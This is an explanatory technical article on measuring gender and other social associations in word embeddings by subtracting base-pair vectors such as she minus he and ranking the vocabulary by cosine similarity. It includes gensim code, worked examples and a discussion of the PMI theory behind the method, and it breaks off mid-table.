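# Measuring historical social bias in word embeddings by vector subtraction and nearest-neighbour ranking

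## Word vectors, cosine similarity and the meaning of bias

A word embedding is a table that gives each word a vector, a list of typically 50 to 300 numbers. A computer program calculates these numbers from a large body of text, using only information about which words occur near each other. Words that people use in similar ways have similar vectors. Programmers have built word embeddings into search engines, translation tools and chatbots.

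The same tables can serve as evidence about the text they were built from. A researcher can subtract the vector for *he* from the vector for *she*, then sort the vocabulary by how closely each word's vector aligns with the result. Words more associated with *she* in the text appear towards one end of the list, and words more associated with *he* towards the other. Researchers have used such comparisons to study how writers treat women and men, occupations and ethnic groups in recent news and in books from past decades.

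### How a program learns the vectors

The two best-known methods are word2vec, from Google, and GloVe, from Stanford. Word2vec comes in two versions, which Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues (2013), in *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space*, introduced together. The "continuous bag-of-words" version uses the surrounding words to predict the word in the middle. The "skip-gram" version goes the other way and uses each word to predict its neighbours. Skip-gram training runs like this:

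1. Give every word two vectors of random numbers, one for when it is the word in the middle and one for when it is a neighbour.
2. Move through the text one word at a time, pairing each word with the words around it, up to ten on either side.
3. For each pair, nudge the numbers so that the dot product of the two vectors (multiply position by position, then add up) rises.
4. Draw a few other words at random and nudge the numbers so that the middle word's dot product with each of them falls.
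5. Go through the whole text, usually several times, then keep the middle-word vectors and throw the neighbour vectors away.

Step 4 is "negative sampling", which Mikolov, Sutskever and colleagues (2013), in *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality*, added later the same year. For a middle word *w*, a true neighbour *c* and random words *n*₁ to *n*ₖ, the program tries to raise

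log σ(*c* · *w*) + log σ(−*n*₁ · *w*) + … + log σ(−*n*ₖ · *w*)

where σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*)) squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Without the random words, the program could score well by pointing every vector the same way. Between 5 and 20 of them work well on a small body of text, and 2 to 5 are enough on a large one. The same paper thins out very common words before training. With its usual setting, a word that makes up 1% of the text loses about 97% of its occurrences, and pronouns such as *she* and *he* are common enough for this to affect them.

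Two words can be close in an embedding without ever appearing together, because closeness comes from appearing near the same words. Even if the text never puts *nurse* and *doctor* in the same sentence, both appear near *patient*, *ward* and *hospital*. Step 3 therefore repeatedly pulls both vectors towards the same neighbour vectors, and they end up pointing in much the same direction.

Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016) point out in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* that *male nurse* is several times more frequent than *female nurse*, because writers often omit the expected gender. Counting adjacent words would therefore associate *nurse* more strongly with *male* than with *female*. In the vectors they studied, however, *nurse* is closer to *female*.

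GloVe reaches a similar result by counting first. Pennington, Socher and Manning (2014), in *GloVe*, make one pass through the text and record how often each word occurs near each other word. They then look for vectors such that, for every pair of words *i* and *j*,

*w*ᵢ · *c*ⱼ + *b*ᵢ + *d*ⱼ ≈ log *X*ᵢⱼ

Here *X*ᵢⱼ is the count, *w*ᵢ is the vector for word *i*, *c*ⱼ is the neighbour vector for word *j*, and *b*ᵢ and *d*ⱼ are single numbers that adjust for how common each word is. Pairs that never occur together get no weight, and rare pairs get little. A pair that occurs once gets about 3% as much weight as a pair that occurs a hundred times.

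The reasoning behind this equation starts with ratios of co-occurrence probabilities. In a text of 6 billion words, *solid* was 8.9 times as likely to occur near *ice* as near *steam*, and *gas* only 0.085 times as likely. *Water* (1.36) and *fashion* (0.96), which do not distinguish *ice* from *steam*, had ratios close to 1. The logarithm of a ratio is a difference between two logarithms, so the embedding represents such contrasts as differences between vectors.

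### Cosine similarity and nearest neighbours

Comparing two vectors takes some school geometry. Let *a* = (3, 4), *b* = (4, 3) and *c* = (−4, 3) be three example vectors. Word vectors have 300 numbers instead of two, but the same geometry applies.

- Dot product: multiply the numbers in matching positions and add the results. *a* · *b* = 3×4 + 4×3 = 24.
- Length: the square root of a vector's dot product with itself. For *a* it is √(9 + 16) = 5.
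- Unit vector: a vector of length 1. Dividing *a* by its length gives (0.6, 0.8).
- Cosine similarity: the dot product divided by both lengths. For *a* and *b* it is 24/(5×5) = 0.96; for *a* and *c* it is 0/(5×5) = 0.
- Nearest neighbour: the vector with the highest cosine similarity to a given one. Of *b* and *c*, the nearest neighbour of *a* is *b*.

Cosine similarity runs from −1 for opposite directions, through 0 for a right angle, to 1 for the same direction. The lengths of the vectors don't affect it. For example, (30, 40) is ten times as long as *a*, but its cosine similarity to *a* is 1. Many researchers, including Bolukbasi and colleagues, first scale every vector to length 1, which makes the cosine equal to the dot product.

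The Stanford NLP Group, which publishes GloVe, gives the example of *frog*, whose nearest neighbours include *frogs*, *toad*, *lizard* and scientific names, such as *litoria* and *rana*, that most English speakers do not know. Two words can have a high cosine similarity without being synonyms. *Man* and *woman* both describe human beings, but people also treat them as opposites. The group cannot represent both facts with one number, so it also looks at the difference between the two vectors.

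### From analogies to bias

The idea that such differences carry meaning goes back to *Linguistic Regularities in Continuous Space Word Representations* (Mikolov, Yih and Zweig, 2013). Subtracting the vector for *man* from the vector for *king* and adding the vector for *woman* gave a result very close to the vector for *queen*. These vectors came from a recurrent neural network trained on 320 million words of broadcast news. This was an older and slower kind of model than word2vec, which is often credited with the example. It solved almost 40% of 8,000 grammatical analogies, such as *good* is to *better* as *rough* is to what. Word2vec then reduced the computation enough to train vectors for the same arithmetic on billions of words.

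In *Rejecting the gender binary* (October 2015), the historian Ben Schmidt trained word2vec on about 14 million student reviews of teachers, subtracted the vector for *he* from the vector for *she*, and listed the words most strongly associated with each gender. Bolukbasi and colleagues ranked occupations similarly in 2016, using vectors from Google News, and credited Schmidt with finding the bias independently. They also proposed a method of debiasing, or altering an embedding so that chosen words are no longer more strongly associated with one group than the other.

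In *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*, Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan (2016) found in GloVe vectors the same associations that psychologists had found in people with the Implicit Association Test. That test measures how fast people sort words into paired categories, and the paper modelled a statistical test for embeddings on it. *Science* published the paper in April 2017. In the University of Bath (2017) announcement, Narayanan warned that AI systems may be perpetuating old patterns of bias that society is trying to leave behind.

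All these studies used static embeddings, which hold one fixed vector per word. Most language systems now use contextual models, such as BERT or the large language models, which give a word a different vector in each sentence. Static embeddings now have a smaller role, but *A New Pair of GloVes* (Carlson, Bauer and Manning, July 2025) describes them as still valuable in settings with few resources, for models that must run with little computation, and for interpretability work. The paper gives this as a reason for updating GloVe but provides no usage figures. Manning also worked on the original GloVe, so the judgement comes from people with a stake in the matter.

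The 2014 vectors had no entry for *covid*, so the team trained new ones on more recent text and tested them on name recognition, the task of marking the people, places and organisations in a passage. On news articles from 2023, accuracy (an F1 score, which penalises both missed names and false ones) rose from 84.5 with the older 300-number vectors to 86.2 with new ones trained mainly on web pages and Reddit. Agreement with human ratings of word similarity fell somewhat. The Stanford NLP Group offers both the 2014 and 2024 files for download, so a ranking is hard to interpret unless its maker says which file it came from.

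### Four things called "bias"

In the Google News vectors, *nurse* lies closer to *she* than to *he*. This association is a fact about the numbers in the vectors, and anyone can check it by downloading them.

A stereotype is a belief about a group that many people hold, and the way to establish that one exists is to ask people. Bolukbasi and colleagues asked crowd workers in the United States whether the associations in the word vectors matched common gender stereotypes.

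Employment data are the place to look for an inequality in the world, such as the small share of men among nurses. For this reason, *Word Embeddings Quantify 100 Years of Gender and Ethnic Stereotypes* (Garg, Schiebinger and colleagues, 2017) compares the vectors with census figures for each occupation.

None of these is enough to establish harm. If a hiring program marks down a man who applies for a nursing job, he loses an opportunity, and nobody could have identified that loss from the vector for *nurse* alone.

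The things called bias often occur together, which is why one word has come to cover them all, but they can also occur separately. In the same vectors, Caliskan and colleagues found associations that are morally neutral, such as those about flowers and insects, others about race or gender that are troubling, and others that simply match the facts, such as which first names belong mostly to women. An association may also correspond to nothing outside the embedding. Zhang, Sneyd and Stevenson (2020), in *Robustness and Reliability of Gender Bias Assessment in Word Embeddings*, still considered it an open question whether the usual measures detect stereotypes in the text, a by-product of the training method, or noise.

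The loose usage has had consequences for research. Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues (2020), in *Language (Technology) is Power*, read 146 papers on "bias" in language technology, 54 of them about embeddings. Under the single label "racial bias" they found three quite different things:

- embeddings in which names common among African Americans lie closer to unpleasant words
- programs that rate the emotion in a sentence differently when only the name in it changes
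- filters that score tweets as more offensive when they contain features of African-American English.

The first two concern how text represents people, and the filters concern how a system treats the people who write.

Blodgett and colleagues sorted the papers using an existing distinction between two kinds of harm. Allocational harm occurs when a system unfairly distributes resources or opportunities, such as credit or jobs. Representational harm occurs when a system portrays a group less favourably than others, demeans it, or fails to recognise that it exists. Thirty of the papers gave allocational harm as a motive, but only four proposed a way to measure or reduce it. This gap was especially common in papers on embeddings, which identified a stereotyped association and described its possible effect on résumé sorting without measuring that effect. Blodgett and colleagues want researchers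 to treat representational harm as serious in itself, and to say who suffers it and why.

Researchers disagree about what "bias" means. Blodgett and colleagues argue that analysing bias involves judging some behaviour harmful, and that this judgement needs defending. Caliskan and colleagues also count harmless preferences as bias, such as a preference for flowers over insects. "Association" is the safer term for what a ranking of word vectors measures, because it does not imply a cause or any harm, both of which require further evidence.

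### Two things called "historical bias"

"Historical bias" can mean bias that a present-day system inherits from the past. Suresh and Guttag (2019), in *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm*, define it as a problem that arises even with perfectly measured and sampled data, when the world "as it is or was" leads a model to produce harmful results. They use word embeddings as their example. Collecting more text of the same kind would not remove this bias, because sampling does not cause it.

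Recently released word vectors can be trained mostly on older text. One of the two new sets of GloVe vectors that Carlson and colleagues released was trained on a 2024 copy of Wikipedia and an archive of newswire from 1994 to 2010. Wikipedia had roughly doubled in size since the 2014 vectors, so they included the archive twice to keep the balance between the two sources. The archive therefore makes up about 74% of the training text, and the vectors mostly reflect how news agencies wrote in those years, although the file has "2024" in its name.

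The other meaning is bias in a past period, studied to learn about that period. Garg and colleagues used nine embeddings, each trained on text from one decade of the twentieth century, and trained another for each year of the *New York Times* from 1988 to 2005, so that they could compare associations between periods. The two meanings are easy to confuse, and Suresh and Guttag cite this decade-by-decade study to support a point about chatbots and translation software.

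The Google News vectors were trained on articles from a span of years, as Garg and colleagues note when they compare the vectors with employment figures for 2015 alone. Each word has a single vector that blends those years, so the vectors cannot show whether an association is growing or fading. A claim about change needs at least two embeddings trained on text from different dates. The texts should also be of similar kinds, because a shift from newspapers to novels could change the results as much as a gap of thirty years.

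## Subtracting two word vectors and ranking the vocabulary

A researcher subtracts one word's vector from another's, such as *he* from *she*. The two words are the base pair, and the result is the difference vector, which some researchers call a semantic axis. Every other word then gets a difference score, which is its cosine similarity to the difference vector. In this example, words closer to *she* have positive scores and words closer to *he* have negative ones.

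### The procedure

1. Load the vectors. Many researchers use the Google News vectors, which Google trained on about 100 billion words. The file holds 3 million words and phrases, with 300 numbers for each.
2. Choose the words to rank. Bolukbasi and colleagues took the 50,000 most frequent entries and dropped those with capital letters, digits, punctuation or 20 or more characters, which left 26,377.
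3. Scale every vector to length 1.
4. Subtract the vector for *he* from the vector for *she*.
5. Compute the cosine similarity between the result and every word.
6. Sort the words by score and read both ends of the list.

This Python code does all six steps with the free library gensim:

```python
import numpy as np
import gensim.downloader as api

vectors = api.load("word2vec-google-news-300")
words = [w for w in vectors.index_to_key[:50000]
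         if w.islower() and w.replace("_", "").isalpha() and len(w) < 20]

M = np.array([vectors[w] for w in words])
M = M / np.linalg.norm(M, axis=1, keepdims=True)   # length 1

d = M[words.index("she")] - M[words.index("he")]
d = d / np.linalg.norm(d)

scores = M @ d
order = np.argsort(scores)
print([words[i] for i in order[:20]])      # he end
print([words[i] for i in order[-20:]])     # she end
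```

Step 3 matters because vectors differ in length, and longer vectors tend to have larger dot products. In an example from Calvin University's *An exercise on bias in word embeddings*, *cat* has a larger dot product with *dog* (19.74) than with itself (19.43). After scaling, its dot product is 0.92 with *dog* and 1.00 with itself.

Gensim also has a one-line shortcut, `most_similar(positive=["she"], negative=["he"])`. As the gensim developer Gordon Mohr explains in *How to interpret negative similarity in word2vec* (2019), the program reverses the sign of every number in a "negative" vector before combining it with the "positive" ones, which amounts to subtraction. The shortcut prints only the words at the *she* end of the ranking, so the user has to swap the two words to see the *he* end. Leaving out *she* produces a different list, of words unlike *he* in any respect. Mohr warns that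 such a list may have no clear interpretation.

The two ends of the ranking are easy to mix up. Schmidt subtracts male words from female ones, but a later step in the published code labels the words with positive scores "masculine". The mistake was harmless there, and checking the scores of *woman* and *man* is enough to catch it.

### The algebra of the score

Let *a* and *b* be the vectors for the base pair and *w* the vector for any other word, all of length 1. The dot product of two such vectors is their cosine similarity, so

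*w* · (*a* − *b*) = *w* · *a* − *w* · *b* = cos(*w*, *a*) − cos(*w*, *b*)

To turn the left-hand side into a cosine, divide it by the lengths of the two vectors. The length of *w* is 1, and the length of the difference vector, written |*a* − *b*|, is usually something else. The difference score is therefore

score(*w*) = [cos(*w*, *a*) − cos(*w*, *b*)] / |*a* − *b*|

The length follows from multiplying out the square:

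|*a* − *b*|² = *a* · *a* − 2(*a* · *b*) + *b* · *b* = 2 − 2cos(*a*, *b*)

so |*a* − *b*| = √(2 − 2cos(*a*, *b*)). The more similar the two base words are, the shorter the difference vector.

Dividing by |*a* − *b*| does not change the order within one ranking, because every word has the same divisor. Some researchers, including Zhang and colleagues, leave it out and use the plain difference between the two cosines. The division matters when comparing two embeddings or two base pairs. *Semantic Properties of cosine based bias scores for word embeddings* (Schröder, Schulz and colleagues, 2024) proves that the plain difference cannot exceed |*a* − *b*|, a limit that depends only on the base words. Suppose a word's cosine with one base word is 0.05 higher than with the other. If the base words have a cosine of 0.92, |*a* − *b*| is 0.4 and the score is 0.125. If they have a cosine of 0.5, |*a*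 − *b*| is 1 and the score is 0.05.

A score of zero means the word is equally close to both base words. It may be very close to both, or it may have nothing to do with either.

### An example with invented vectors

Here are six invented words with four numbers each. All the vectors have length 1.

| Word | Vector | Cosine with *she* | Cosine with *he* | Difference score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *she* | (0.28, 0.96, 0, 0) | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.28 |
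| *he* | (−0.28, 0.96, 0, 0) | 0.84 | 1.00 | −0.28 |
| *nurse* | (0.36, 0.48, 0.48, 0.64) | 0.56 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| *captain* | (−0.48, 0.36, 0.80, 0) | 0.21 | 0.48 | −0.48 |
| *person* | (0, 0.96, 0.28, 0) | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0 |
| *doctor* | (0, 0.6, 0.8, 0) | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0 |

Subtracting *he* from *she* gives (0.56, 0, 0, 0). The 0.96 that the two words share cancels, leaving only the first number. The length of this vector is 0.56, which matches √(2 − 2 × 0.8432). For *nurse*, the cosines with *she* and *he* are 0.5616 and 0.36, so the score is (0.5616 − 0.36)/0.56 = 0.36. In this example, each word's score is the first number in its vector.

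The nearest neighbours of *she*, in order, are *person*, *he*, *doctor*, *nurse* and *captain*, with *doctor* slightly closer than *nurse*. Ranking by *she* minus *he* puts *nurse* first and leaves *person* and *doctor* in the middle. The rankings differ because a word can be close to *she* for any reason, including being a pronoun or referring to a human being, whereas subtraction removes whatever *she* and *he* have in common.

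The same thing happens with real text. In Schmidt's vectors from student reviews of teachers, the twenty nearest neighbours of *she* include *her*, *lady*, *bubbly* and *ditzy*, but also *and*, *that*, *very*, *it* and *to*. The last five are common words that students use in reviews of any teacher.

Skipping the scaling step can distort the scores, as the invented words show. If the vector for *he* were twice as long, (−0.56, 1.92, 0, 0), its direction and its cosine with every word would stay the same, but the difference vector would become (0.84, −0.96, 0, 0). *Person* would then score −0.72, and even *nurse* would fall on the *he* side, at −0.12. Doubling is an exaggeration, but any difference in length between the two base words' vectors shifts the scores in this way.

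### How large real scores are

Real difference scores may look small to readers used to correlations. In the Google News vectors, *man* and *woman* have a cosine similarity of 0.77, according to the University of Pittsburgh's *Word Vectors Demo*, which makes |*a* − *b*| about 0.68. The score of *woman* on *woman* minus *man* is then (1 − 0.77)/0.68, or about 0.34, which corresponds to an angle of 70 degrees. The first base word always scores half of |*a* − *b*|. The score for *woman* is low because most of its vector is shared with *man*, and subtraction removes the shared part.

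Other words can score higher than the base word, as *nurse* does in the invented example, but most score close to zero. Zhang and colleagues computed the plain difference of cosines for 48,088 common words in the Google News vectors, using ten gendered base pairs. The scores formed a rough bell curve with a mean of −0.001 and a standard deviation of 0.053. For a base pair as similar as *man* and *woman*, dividing by 0.68 gives a standard deviation of about 0.08. A difference score of 0.3 is therefore very unusual compared with an ordinary score such as 0.05.

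A score close to zero can easily change sign, even between the singular and plural of a word. In *Word Bias*, an online course module that uses the Google News vectors, *surgeon* scores −0.048 on *she* minus *he*, which puts it slightly on the *he* side. Zhang and colleagues found that the plural, *surgeons*, falls on the *she* side.

Small gaps between large cosines also appear in newer models. The GDELT Project's *The severe gender racial bias in embedding search* reports cosines from an embedding model of the kind now used with large language models. *Doctor* has a cosine of 0.702 with *man* and 0.695 with *woman*, while *nurse* has a cosine of 0.625 with *man* and 0.664 with *woman*. Because *nurse* has a high cosine with both words, its gender association shows up only when the two cosines are compared.

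A score of zero does not always separate the two groups. *Word Embeddings*, a course script on text analysis in R, subtracts *male* from *female* using vectors from fastText, another program for learning static embeddings. *Stallion* scores −0.275 and *mare* −0.149, so both fall on the male side, as do *Felix* (−0.157) and *Felicia* (−0.067). The female word in each pair correctly scores higher, but all four scores are too low, possibly because the script subtracts unscaled vectors.

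However, scaling does not always prevent this. Bolukbasi and colleagues scaled their vectors and still found both *male* and *female* on the female side of their gender direction, with *female* further out. They suggest that phrases such as *male nurse* may be responsible. Comparing a word's score with those of similar words is therefore safer than sorting words into "male" and "female" by sign alone.

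### Words for teachers in student reviews

Schmidt converted the reviews to lower case and removed most names, then ranked words using vectors with 500 numbers per word. The chart showed only words that scored above 0.25 or below −0.25 on *she* minus *he*. They included pronouns, as expected, but also words of praise and abuse. *Spunky*, *ditzy*, *flighty*, *feminist* and *goddess* were on the female side, and *jerk* and *prick* were on the male side.

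The cut-off of 0.25 kept the chart to a readable size. Schmidt did not derive it from a statistical test, and it should not be reused for other embeddings, where |*a* − *b*| and the spread of scores will differ.

Schmidt then gave each word a second score, for praise against criticism, by subtracting the vectors for *bad* and *worst* from those for *good* and *best*. Combining the two scores produced four lists: positive and negative words for women, and the same for men. This is a good way to use the method on a body of text because a ranking by gender alone mixes compliments with insults.

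The ranking does not show why students use these words differently. They may call a woman *flighty* for behaviour they would describe differently in a man. Women and men may also teach different subjects, and students may praise a chemistry teacher and a dance teacher in different words. Checking whether subject matters would require comparing reviews of women and men who teach the same one.

### Occupations in the Google News vectors

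Bolukbasi and colleagues ranked occupations on *she* minus *he*, leaving out words such as *businesswoman*, whose spelling indicates gender. The table lists the twelve most extreme occupations at each end, in the original order. The scores come from *Word Bias*, which recalculated them for all but three of the occupations.

| Rank | Towards *she* | Score | Towards *he* | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
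| 1 | homemaker | 0.360 | maestro | −0.203 |
| 2 | nurse | 0.333 | skipper | −0.177 |
| 3 | receptionist | 0.329 | protege | −0.148 |
| 4 | librarian | 0.300 | philosopher | −0.155 |
| 5 | socialite | 0.310 | captain | −0.130 |
| 6 | hairdresser | 0.307 | architect | −0.151 |
| 7 | nanny | 0.287 | financier | −0.145 |
| 8 | bookkeeper | 0.264 | warrior | −0.120 |
| 9 | stylist | 0.252 | broadcaster | −0.124 |
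| 10 | housekeeper | 0.260 | magician | −0.110 |
| 11 | interior designer | – | fighter pilot | – |
| 12 | guidance counselor | – | boss | −0.090 |

The scores do not exactly follow the ranks. *Librarian*, for example, is fourth in the original list but scores lower than *socialite* and *hairdresser*. One likely reason is that the code in *Word Bias* subtracts unscaled vectors. Differences of this size between neighbouring ranks mean very little.

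The *she* scores are also further from zero. Even *stylist*, the lowest *she* score in the table, is further from zero than *maestro*. The *he* list also looks less like a list of jobs. *Protege* is not an occupation in the ordinary sense, and in news articles *captain* and *skipper* probably often refer to the captains of men's sports teams. Reading some of the sentences that contain a word is an easy way to find out what its score reflects.

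Ten crowd workers judged whether each occupation was stereotypically female, stereotypically male or neutral. The Spearman correlation between their judgements and the word-vector scores was 0.51. Spearman correlation compares two rank orders and is 1 when they are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. The paper describes the agreement as strong, but at 0.51 many occupations still rank differently in the two orders.

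The same paper reports a second test with more impressive results. Crowd workers suggested words that they associated with each gender, and the researchers kept the 50 most frequent suggestions for women and the 50 most frequent for men. Checking whether a word's vector was closer to *she* or to *he* gave the expected answer for 89% of stereotyped words, such as *sewing* and *football*, and 92% of words that are gendered by definition, such as *waitress*. This test was easier, since words that many people suggest are likely to be the clearest cases. It also checked only which gender each word was closer to, whereas the correlation of 0.51 depends on the order of all the occupations, including those near the middle.

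Most occupations are near the middle. The researchers combined ten base pairs into a gender direction, and the 327 occupations were on average only 0.08 from zero along it. A list of the top twelve makes occupations look much more gendered than the full ranking would.

Bolukbasi and colleagues also ranked the occupations with GloVe vectors trained on a web crawl. The two rankings had a Spearman correlation of 0.81, which is good evidence that the associations are not a quirk of word2vec or Google News. The correlation doesn't show that the associations are stereotypes, because two methods that both learn from neighbouring words could share errors.

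More recent work has tried the method on large language models, which also begin with a table that gives each token (a word or part of a word) one fixed vector, before later layers adjust it to the sentence. Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline (2025), in *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings*, took these tables from Google's Gemma 3 models and scored 301 words on 28 scales, such as *kind* to *cruel* and *foolish* to *wise*. For each scale, they averaged the difference vectors of ten pairs of opposites. The scores correlated at 0.3 to 0.7 with ratings from a survey of 1,750 people in the United States. Bolukbasi and colleagues found a correlation of 0.51 for gender in 2016, in the middle of this range, although the two studies used different correlation statistics.

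### Softball minus football

The base words do not have to refer to people. Bolukbasi and colleagues also ranked occupations on *minorities* minus *whites* and on *softball* minus *football*. The five occupations closest to *softball* were *pitcher*, *bookkeeper*, *receptionist*, *registered nurse* and *waitress*. The five closest to *football* included *footballer*, *businessman* and *maestro*.

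*Pitcher* and *footballer* are there because of the sports themselves. Bookkeepers have no obvious connection with softball, and the researchers suspected an indirect association: news articles associate both *bookkeeper* and *softball* with women, which brings their vectors closer together. To estimate how much of the similarity between two words comes from gender, they used the formula

β(*w*, *v*) = [cos(*w*, *v*) − cos(*w*′, *v*′)] / cos(*w*, *v*)

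where *w*′ and *v*′ are the two vectors after removing the part that lies along the gender direction. With the invented vectors, this means replacing the first number with 0. The cosine between *nurse* and *she* then drops from 0.56 to 0.51, so gender accounts for about 8% of their similarity.

Gender accounted for 67% of the similarity between *softball* and *receptionist*, compared with 35% for *waitress*, 29% for *registered nurse*, 20% for *bookkeeper* and −1% for *pitcher*. For *football*, the share was 42% with *maestro*, 31% with *businessman* and 2% with *footballer*. When the researchers removed the gender direction from the vectors of gender-neutral words and ranked the occupations again, *infielder* and *major leaguer* joined *pitcher* at the top of the *softball* list, and *receptionist* and *waitress* moved down. *Bookkeeper* stayed in the top five, which fits its lower percentage.

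Each of these percentages is a share of the original similarity, so two words that have little in common can still have a high β. The formula also counts only what lies along one gender direction, so any gender association elsewhere in the vectors goes into the remainder. *Word Bias* plots ten words from the two ends of this ranking, and those nearer *softball* also tend to be nearer *she*. Since these are the most extreme words, the plot cannot show how strong the link is among ordinary occupations.

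## What the difference between two word vectors measures

Subtracting the vector for *he* from the vector for *she* cancels whatever the two have in common. In theory, word2vec's vectors are a compressed record of how often each word occurs near every other word, and the difference between two vectors corresponds to a ratio between those counts. Real vectors follow this theory only approximately.

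### Pointwise mutual information

Pointwise mutual information (PMI) compares how often two words occur near each other with how often they would do so by chance:

PMI(*w*, *c*) = log [*p*(*w*, *c*) / (*p*(*w*) × *p*(*c*))]

Here *p*(*w*, *c*) is the share of all pairs of neighbouring words that consist of *w* and *c*, while *p*(*w*) and *p*(*c*) are the shares that contain each word. The logarithm is natural. PMI is 0 when two words occur together as often as would be expected by chance, positive when they occur together more often, and negative when less often.

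Suppose a text contains 10 million pairs of neighbouring words, and *nurse* is the neighbour in 5,000 of them. These counts are invented:

| Word | All pairs | Pairs with *nurse* | Expected by chance | PMI with *nurse* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *she* | 50,000 | 100 | 25 | log 4 = 1.39 |
| *he* | 250,000 | 125 | 125 | log 1 = 0 |

In this text, *nurse* occurs near *he* more often than near *she*, but only because *he* is five times as common. Pointwise mutual information (PMI) corrects for this difference in word frequency.

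Levy and Goldberg (2014), in *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization*, proved that skip-gram training with negative sampling aims at PMI, although the program never calculates it. Take one word *w* and one neighbour *c*. The program raises their dot product each time they occur together, and lowers it each time it draws *c* as a random word for *w*. As the dot product grows, the upward nudges get smaller and the downward ones larger. They balance when

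*w* · *c* = log (real occurrences / random draws) = PMI(*w*, *c*) − log *k*

where *k* is the number of random words per real pair. With *k* = 5, the dot product with *nurse* would be 1.39 − 1.61 = −0.22 for *she* and −1.61 for *he*.

### From PMI to a ratio

Let *a* and *b* be the vectors for *she* and *he*. Subtracting one dot product from the other gives

(*a* − *b*) · *c* = PMI(*a*, *c*) − PMI(*b*, *c*) = log [*p*(*c*|*a*) / *p*(*c*|*b*)]

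where *p*(*c*|*a*) is the share of *a*'s neighbours that are *c*. In the example, *nurse* makes up 0.2% of the neighbours of *she* and 0.05% of the neighbours of *he*. It is four times as frequent near *she*, and log 4 is 1.39.

Subtraction isolates this ratio because the other terms in the formula are the same for both base words, so they cancel. These include the overall frequency of *nurse* and log *k*. *Analogies Explained* (2019) describes log *k* as an artefact of the training method that is large enough to matter beside typical PMI values. A word that is equally frequent near *she* and *he* scores log 1 = 0, however common it is overall.

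Valentini, Rosati and colleagues (2021), in *On the interpretation and significance of bias metrics in texts*, calculated the same ratio from English Wikipedia without vectors. They counted words within a ten-word window of eight female words, such as *she* and *daughter*, and eight male ones. *Nurse* scored 1.32, meaning it was 3.7 times as frequent near the female words as near the male ones.

The proof assumes that each vector has enough numbers to reproduce every PMI value, but real vectors have too few. Levy and Goldberg trained vectors on 1.5 billion words of Wikipedia and measured how far the training score fell short of its best possible value. With five random words per pair, the shortfall was 39% for vectors of 100 numbers, 36% for 500 and 7% for 1,000. With fifteen random words, it was between 6% and 8% at all three sizes. Training gives more weight to frequent pairs, so the errors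 are larger for rare pairs, and the ratio is less reliable for an uncommon occupation than for *nurse*.

Pairs that never occur together have a PMI of minus infinity, which no vector can reproduce. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) uses a closely related quantity that stays finite. If two words occur together *r* times as often as chance predicts, it equals 2(*r* − 1)/(*r* + 1). For *r* = 4 this is 1.2, close to the PMI of 1.39, and for *r* = 0 it is −2. Recent theory treats word2vec's vectors as a summary of the strongest patterns in a table of these values. On that account, the log ratio is a good approximation only for moderate associations.

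### Direct co-occurrence and shared contexts

A larger gap between the formula and the rankings is that they use different kinds of vector. The formula multiplies the difference vector by a neighbour vector, also called a context vector, but the program normally throws those away, so a ranking multiplies it by another word vector instead.

The dot product of a word vector and a neighbour vector reflects how often the two words occur near each other, which researchers call first-order association. The similarity between two word vectors also reflects second-order association, which means that the words share neighbours, as *nurse* and *doctor* do. A ranking therefore depends on shared neighbours as well as direct co-occurrence.

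This is how *nurse* can be closer to *female* than to *male* even though *male nurse* is more common than *female nurse*. Bolukbasi and colleagues also give the reverse case of *female quarterback*, which is many times more common than *male quarterback*. Someone who counted only these phrases would conclude that *nurse* is a more male word than *quarterback*.

The misleading result in the example comes from counting two particular phrases, and a better choice of words to count can avoid it. Valentini and colleagues also counted direct co-occurrences, in Wikipedia, and found that *nurse* was strongly associated with female words. They used a wider window and included pronouns, which writers use whether or not a person's gender is surprising.

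Direct counts can also do about as well as vectors overall. In the same study, PMI scores for occupations had a correlation of 0.69 with the share of women in each occupation in the United States, compared with 0.71 for scores from either skip-gram or GloVe. Counts are easier to explain, since a researcher can look up the sentences behind a score. They also avoid a dependence on word frequency that *The Undesirable Dependence on Frequency of Gender Bias Metrics* (2023) found in scores from both kinds of vectors. Vectors work better for rare words because they can use evidence from synonyms, which a researcher using counts has to add by hand.

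The log ratio would apply exactly to a ranking if each neighbour vector were the corresponding word vector multiplied by some fixed number. *The strange geometry of skip-gram with negative sampling* (Mimno and Thompson, 2017) compared the two sets of vectors after training on a sample of Wikipedia. In GloVe they were nearly identical. In word2vec they pointed in almost opposite directions, because the random words push them apart early in training. *Context Vectors are Reflections of Word Vectors in Half the Dimensions* (Assylbekov and Takhanov, 2019) derived a different relationship mathematically, but it also rules out simple copies.

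The two sets of vectors cannot be identical. A vector's dot product with itself is never negative, so if the sets were identical, every word would have to occur near itself at least as often as chance predicts. But writers seldom use a word like *although* twice within a few words.

A word with a high score on *she* minus *he* appears in contexts more like those of *she* than those of *he*. It usually also appears more often near *she*, but finding out how many times more often requires counting in the original text.

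### Why different word pairs give similar directions

Researchers often treat *she* minus *he*, *woman* minus *man* and *queen* minus *king* as versions of one gender direction. The directions match only if the ratio *p*(*c*|*queen*)/*p*(*c*|*king*) equals *p*(*c*|*woman*)/*p*(*c*|*man*) for every neighbouring word *c*. Earlier theories assumed this equality. *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings* (Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues, 2025) derives it from a simple model of how words occur together.

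The model treats each word as a set of attributes, each with two possible values, such as royal or not royal and female or male. Each attribute affects co-occurrence independently. In the simplest version, an attribute has a strength *s* between 0 and 1. If two words share its value, the rate at which they occur together is multiplied by 1 + *s*. If they differ, it is multiplied by 1 − *s*. The model multiplies the factors for all the attributes together, and PMI turns this product into a sum because it is a logarithm.

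Suppose royalty has a strength of 0.5 and gender a strength of 0.6. *Man* and *king* have the same gender but differ in royalty, so they occur together 1.6 × 0.5 = 0.8 times as often as chance predicts, and their PMI is log 0.8 = −0.22. The other values follow in the same way:

| Word | PMI with *man* | PMI with *woman* | PMI with *king* | PMI with *queen* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *man* | 0.88 | −0.51 | −0.22 | −1.61 |
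| *woman* | −0.51 | 0.88 | −1.61 | −0.22 |
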